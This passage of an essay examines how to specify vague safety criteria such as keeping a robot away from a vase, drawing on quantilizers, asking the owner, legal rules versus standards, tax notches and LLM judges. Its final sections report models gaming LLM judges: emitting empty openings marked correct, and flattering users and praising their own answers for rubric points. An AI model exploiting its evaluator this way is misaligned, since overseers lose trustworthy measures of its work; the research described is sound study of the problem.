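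The bound also weakens with repetition. If some harm depends on a particular pair of choices on two trips, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately each time can make that pair 100 times as likely, not 10. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the method's known weaknesses. The method also needs a trustworthy base distribution. If the people in the recordings were careless with vases, the robot will be too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

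### Asking the owner

A robot can ask for help instead of guessing, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide. A language model scores the possible actions, and the designers use past instructions with known answers to find a cut-off that the right action nearly always reaches. The robot goes ahead if only one action reaches the cut-off and asks for help if several do.

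Suppose the owner says "put the cup near the lamp", and the language model scores the side table 0.55, the shelf 0.35 and the floor 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.2, two options remain, so the robot asks the owner which one to use. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduced how often robots needed help by training the language model to leave fewer options above the cut-off.

Scores can also fail to show when a robot should ask for clarification. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instructs its language model to give scores that add up to 1 and never to give every option zero. If none of the options is really near the lamp, the scores can't show this, and one bad option may stand out enough for the robot to go ahead. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system on 60 ambiguous requests. The system resolved 35 and flagged 16 as uncertain,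 but it did neither for the other 9, so a rule that asks only when the system is uncertain would have missed them.

A robot can also decide whether to ask a question by comparing its benefit with the penalty for asking. *MIGU* (2026) describes a robot that interprets speech and pointing gestures, then weighs the task's expected reward against that penalty to decide whether to act or ask a yes-or-no question. The vase example illustrates this calculation. If the owner's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 m, and satisfying her is worth 1 m of driving, the best clearance without asking is the 1.64 m found earlier, which has a 76% chance of satisfying her.

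If the robot first asks whether 1.25 m is enough, it can pass at 1.25 m after a "yes" and at 2 m after a "no", and be sure of satisfying the owner either way. On average, this question saves 22 cm of driving. A second question, about the midpoint of the remaining range, saves another 11 cm. The robot should stop asking when the next question would save too little driving to justify bothering the owner.

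Each answer halves the range, so four questions would narrow 1.5 m to about 9 cm, and eight would narrow it to 6 mm. But this assumes the owner has an exact threshold and can report it. With a vague word, the questions soon reach borderline cases. *DAPPER* (2025) asked people to compare pairs of robot behaviours. They called about 60% of very similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time, and always right once the difference was large enough.

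The robot should therefore not simply ask about whatever it is least sure of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about what the person wants, measured as

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her preferences.

If the owner would answer a borderline question almost at random, both terms are large and their difference is close to zero. The formula favours questions that she can answer reliably and the robot can't yet predict, such as whether she minds a fast pass at 1.5 m. She can still settle a borderline case by choosing a distance, but that is a decision, and she might choose differently tomorrow.

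A robot can also hand over control instead of asking about a word. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a theoretical agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects little gain from an untried scheme that might bring a large loss. If its predicted reward falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

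They prove that the agent eventually performs nearly as well, on average, as its best mentor. They also prove that while the agent is acting for itself, it won't be the first to do anything that a computer can check and that has a sufficiently simple description. "Passing within 50 cm of the vase" should count as such a description, as should the versions with 60 or 70 cm. The agent would then respect many thresholds at once, without the designer choosing among them. But if a mentor once passes at 40 cm, this guarantee no longer stops the agent from doing the same.

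### What the designer must know in advance

| Remedy | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Safety margin | The right threshold, and how large the errors are |
| Averaging over sharpenings | The probability of each sharpening, and how much driving a satisfied owner is worth |
| Meeting every sharpening | The largest distance anyone could mean |
| Cautious concept | Which features of the approved examples matter |
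| Quantilizer | A trustworthy record of ordinary behaviour, and a suitable q |
| Asking | Which options to offer, what a question costs, and which questions the owner can answer |

The designer can easily measure the robot's errors by driving it round an empty room, and can film people to learn how they cross it. The largest distance that "away from" could require is harder to find, because filming more people may only add more borderline cases. Combining two remedies also doesn't by itself make up for what either one lacks. If the designer adds the 23 cm margin to a requirement to meet every threshold up to 2 m, the robot passes the vase at 2.23 m, only 27 cm from the wall, when the owner may have been happy with 1 m.

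## Keeping the word vague and judging afterwards

The owner might accept several distances because she never had an exact one in mind. She could tell the robot to keep a reasonable distance from the vase, then judge each trip herself afterwards. Lawmakers have long faced the same choice. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour sets a number in advance, while a law against driving faster than is reasonable leaves a court to decide later whether a driver broke it.

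### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the ban on unreasonable speed a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule usually takes more effort to write, but a standard takes more effort each time somebody applies it, because both the driver and the court have to work out what it requires. Rules therefore tend to take less effort overall for situations that come up often, and standards for rare or varied ones.

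Suppose it takes ten hours of trials to find a good distance from the vase, and five minutes to judge one trip from a video. Judging will have taken as long as the trials after 120 trips, or after 12,000 if the owner reviews only one trip in a hundred. Aviation engineers did the initial work when they turned "well clear" from a standard into a rule for drones, which they could then apply to millions of simulated encounters.

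Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule need not be simple. A designer could require a distance of 50 cm from a vase and 10 cm from a beanbag, and double both at full speed. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how detailed to make a rule as a separate choice from when to decide what it requires. If a 50 cm rule forbids harmless passes and allows dangerous ones, a more detailed rule may help as much as a standard would.

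### Fifteen feet and eight feet

Protesters in western New York blocked the doorways of clinics that performed abortions, and crowded, grabbed and shoved people going in. A federal judge ordered them to stay 15 ft from doorways and driveways, and from any person or vehicle entering or leaving. In *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network of Western New York* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fixed zones but struck down the ones that moved with people and vehicles.

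One objection was that 15 ft is too far for a normal conversation or for handing out a leaflet. Another was that protesters would struggle to keep their distance from a moving person. The pavement outside one clinic was 17 ft wide, so a protester walking beside a patient would have to step into the street unless the patient kept within 2 ft of the far edge. A protester walking backwards in front of the patient might come too close to somebody else.

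The number was exact, but protesters could not easily tell whether they were obeying it. The Court suspected that hearings would be about whether someone who thought they were 15 ft away had strayed to 14 or 13 ft. Cautious protesters would avoid speech that the order allowed. An exact threshold can therefore leave people as unsure as a vague word if they can't measure the distance. A robot with a range sensor would have less trouble, though it would still need room to move.

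Three years later, in *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an 8 ft limit by six votes to three. Colorado law made it illegal, within 100 ft of the entrance to a health care facility, to "knowingly approach" within 8 ft of someone without consent in order to offer a leaflet, show a sign, protest or counsel. The majority considered 8 ft close enough for normal conversation. Because the law covered only knowing approaches, a protester could stand still while people walked past and would not break the law by misjudging the distance.

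The cases differed in more than distance, because Colorado's limit was a law for everyone, whereas the New York order was an injunction against particular protesters. The Court applies a stricter test to injunctions that restrict speech than to general laws that do.

The majority admitted that the Colorado law would sometimes stop a harmless approach. But a law against harassment alone would require someone to judge accurately whether each movement near a patient was harassing, which is hard. A "bright-line prophylactic rule" avoided that judgement. Some vagueness remained, and the law's challengers asked whether stretching out an arm counts as approaching. The Court replied that such doubtful cases were not enough to strike down a law that was clear in most of its uses.

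The Colorado law also differs from a clearance test because it depends on who approaches whom. The Supreme Court pointed out that a leafletter could stand beside the path and hold out leaflets to people passing within reach. Someone who wanted to get as close as possible could therefore wait at a narrow spot near the entrance. A robot under the same law could park beside a doorway and be within a foot of everyone who used it.

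### Crowding at a known line

The best measurements of how people behave near a legal threshold concern money rather than distance. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studies notches in Pakistan's income tax, which are points at which a person's whole tax bill jumps. According to a chapter with the same title as the paper in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a self-employed person earning 500,000 rupees owed 12,500 rupees more tax if they earned one more rupee, so someone who earned 505,000 kept less than someone who earned 500,000.

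The data covered about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. The researchers counted taxpayers in narrow income bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from each notch, to estimate how many people would have been near it if the notch didn't exist. Many people report round numbers, and the notches are also at round numbers, so the main analysis left out everyone who reported an income that was a multiple of 1,000.

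At the four higher notches analysed for the self-employed, the surplus of people just below the line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a 500-rupee band. For wage earners, the surplus was 30% to 80% of the expected height of the curve. Each surplus came with a shortage above the line.

About 90% of the expected number of wage earners, and between 51% and 86% of the expected number of self-employed people, stayed in the income ranges where earning less would have left them with more money. Some had apparently misunderstood the tax schedule, and others could not easily change their income. Neither limitation applies to a route planner, so it will move to the threshold whenever that improves its score.

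Another notch depended on whether people counted as self-employed. The tax office put them in that category, and usually taxed them more heavily, if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Among people who also had other income, Waseem found more than expected with a self-employment share just below 50%, and fewer above it. "Self-employed" naturally describes someone who mostly works for themselves, but once a 50% threshold affected their tax rate, people had a reason to adjust their share.

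An earlier version of the study, Kleven and Waseem (2012), *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, also examined a 2008 reform that in effect removed the jumps in wage earners' total tax bills, so that only the tax rate on each extra rupee changed abruptly at certain incomes. The crowding at the old notches disappeared, and the new schedule produced little or none, which is strong evidence that the jumps had caused the crowding. The same version estimates that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings and the rest a change in what they reported. A robot could likewise satisfy a distance test by moving away from the vase or by changing what its sensor records.

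### Why leave a word vague?

People can go right up to a limit only if they know where it is. *Statutory Clarity* quotes a remark from Britain's House of Lords that people who skate on thin ice can't expect a sign at the exact spot where they will fall in. On this view, vagueness keeps people well away from the forbidden conduct.

Whether it does so depends on the penalty. Suppose the robot minimizes its path length plus the expected penalty for passing too close, with the penalty expressed in metres of driving. Hitting the vase incurs no extra penalty. The robot either knows that the judge's line is at 1.25 m or believes that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 m:

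| Penalty | Clearance with a known line | Clearance with an unknown line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.25 m | 0 (through the vase) |
| 1.0 m | 1.25 m | 1.64 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 m | 2.00 m |

If the penalty is large, a robot that is unsure where the judge will draw the line stays farther away than it would from a known line. But when the penalty is small, a modest detour is no longer worth making, because the judge may punish the robot anyway. Uncertainty can also deter too much, as the Supreme Court feared when it considered protesters who could not be sure of their distance.

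Legal philosophers have also defended vague laws for reasons other than deterrence. Timothy Endicott argues that precision can itself be arbitrary. A 50 cm rule treats 49 cm and 51 cm differently for no reason the owner would recognise, and it treats a slow pass and a fast one alike. Leaving the word vague lets a judge consider speed, the wet floor and whatever else matters.

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, answers the complaint that a vague legal standard gives people too little guidance. His main example is an Ohio law about "reasonable speed" that came before a court in 1917. Such a law requires drivers to consider which speed suits the road, the weather and the traffic. Waldron thinks this is a kind of guidance that respects people's ability to reason. It depends on that ability, which a planner that only measures clearance lacks.

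Some of these benefits may not come from vagueness. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius discusses Roy Sorensen's claim that most arguments for vague law confuse vagueness with generality. In 1955, the Supreme Court ordered the desegregation of schools "with all deliberate speed". The phrase was general because it let districts proceed in different ways. It also had borderline cases, and Sorensen thinks that these served no purpose and that judges who rule on them must pretend to have found an answer. Lanius disagrees on both points. Sorensen's distinction is still helpful for the vase. The owner benefits from letting the judge take speed into account, but there is no obvious benefit to her in making the judge choose between 83 and 84 cm.

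### Notice, equal treatment and discretion

US courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness. *Vagueness Principles* (Hessick, 2017) gives the usual objections: vague laws fail to give people enough notice, lead to arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement, and give too much power to the officials who enforce them. The robot's owner could also enforce a vague rule arbitrarily. She might accept a pass at 80 cm on Monday and object to an identical one on Tuesday because she was tired, and the robot could not have known that she would object.

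Hessick adds that precise laws can cause the same problems if they cover so much that officials must choose whom to prosecute. If the owner demanded 2 m of clearance in a corridor 2 m wide, every trip would break the rule, and she would still decide which ones to complain about.

Waldron's *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* discusses a further difficulty with value words such as "reasonable", whose indeterminacy he doesn't count as vagueness in the philosophers' sense. People first apply the word to their own conduct and officials later apply it again, so the two judgements may differ. A standard therefore works best when both sides can expect to agree. Two drivers from the same town may well agree on what speed is reasonable, but a robot has no sense of reasonable speed unless someone supplies it.

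### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a badly specified reward to a contract that doesn't cover everything that can happen. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every event, writing more terms takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. In one of the paper's examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its way. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk around it, because she knows that her employer, and if necessary a court, would read the contract as including a duty not to break things.

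They conclude that designers should expect rewards to be incomplete, and that AI systems will need a way to fill the gaps as people do. In the example, the vase is safe because the worker knows the shared norms. Adding "take reasonable care" to the robot's instructions would help only if the robot could predict what people would call reasonable and had a reason to act on that prediction.

### A language model as the judge

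Language models have learned a great deal about such norms from text, so a designer can give one the vague criterion and let it judge. This makes a standard easier to apply, because a verdict that takes a person five minutes may take a model a few seconds. The robot can also get the verdict before it acts, which gives the standard content in advance and, by Kaplow's definition, makes it more like a rule.

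*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this method for medical advice. 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for answers in 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each answer met. It agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. That is about as much agreement as one could reasonably expect on vague criteria, but similar overall agreement doesn't mean that the model sets its threshold where any particular doctor would.

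The model may also draw the line inconsistently. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of deliberately similar answers, then swapped their order and asked again. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of the pairs. Newer models may do better. People also have trouble ranking similar options, though a change of order is a poor reason to change a verdict.

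Even identical requests can produce different results. Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model set to choose the most probable next word every time, and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches, whose size changed the order in which the GPU added numbers, and therefore how the results were rounded. These rounding differences are tiny and should not affect a clear case, but if "near" and "not near" are almost tied, the verdict on the robot could depend on how many other people were using the server.

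### Training against the judge

A judge that works well on ordinary behaviour may fail once a model is trained to produce whatever the judge accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether answers matched a reference solution. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and produced only short openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge marked as correct. It was exploiting the judge's errors rather than a vague criterion, since an opening with no answer in it can't match the solution. The researchers trained a new judge with such openings as examples of failure, which made it much harder to fool in this way.

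Looser criteria allow subtler exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues trained a model using scores on written criteria, some about style and tone. The model learned to raise its score by complimenting the user and praising its own answer, so they had to add a criterion against both.

Training also weakens the deterrent effect of vagueness, because a robot can receive thousands of verdicts. If the judge always draws the line at 83 cm, the robot can find that line and settle there. If the judge's verdicts vary at random between 0.5 and 2 m, with "away" becoming steadily more likely as distance increases, the average reward is the same graded curve that a designer might have drawn by hand. Either way, the judge's verdicts supply the number or curve that the designer kept the word vague to avoid choosing.

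A designer can keep a second judge out of training and use it only to check the finished robot. This can reveal that the robot has learned the first judge's mistakes, if the second judge doesn't share them. But if the designer trains twenty robots and keeps the one the second judge rates highest, that judge's verdicts have become part of the objective too.
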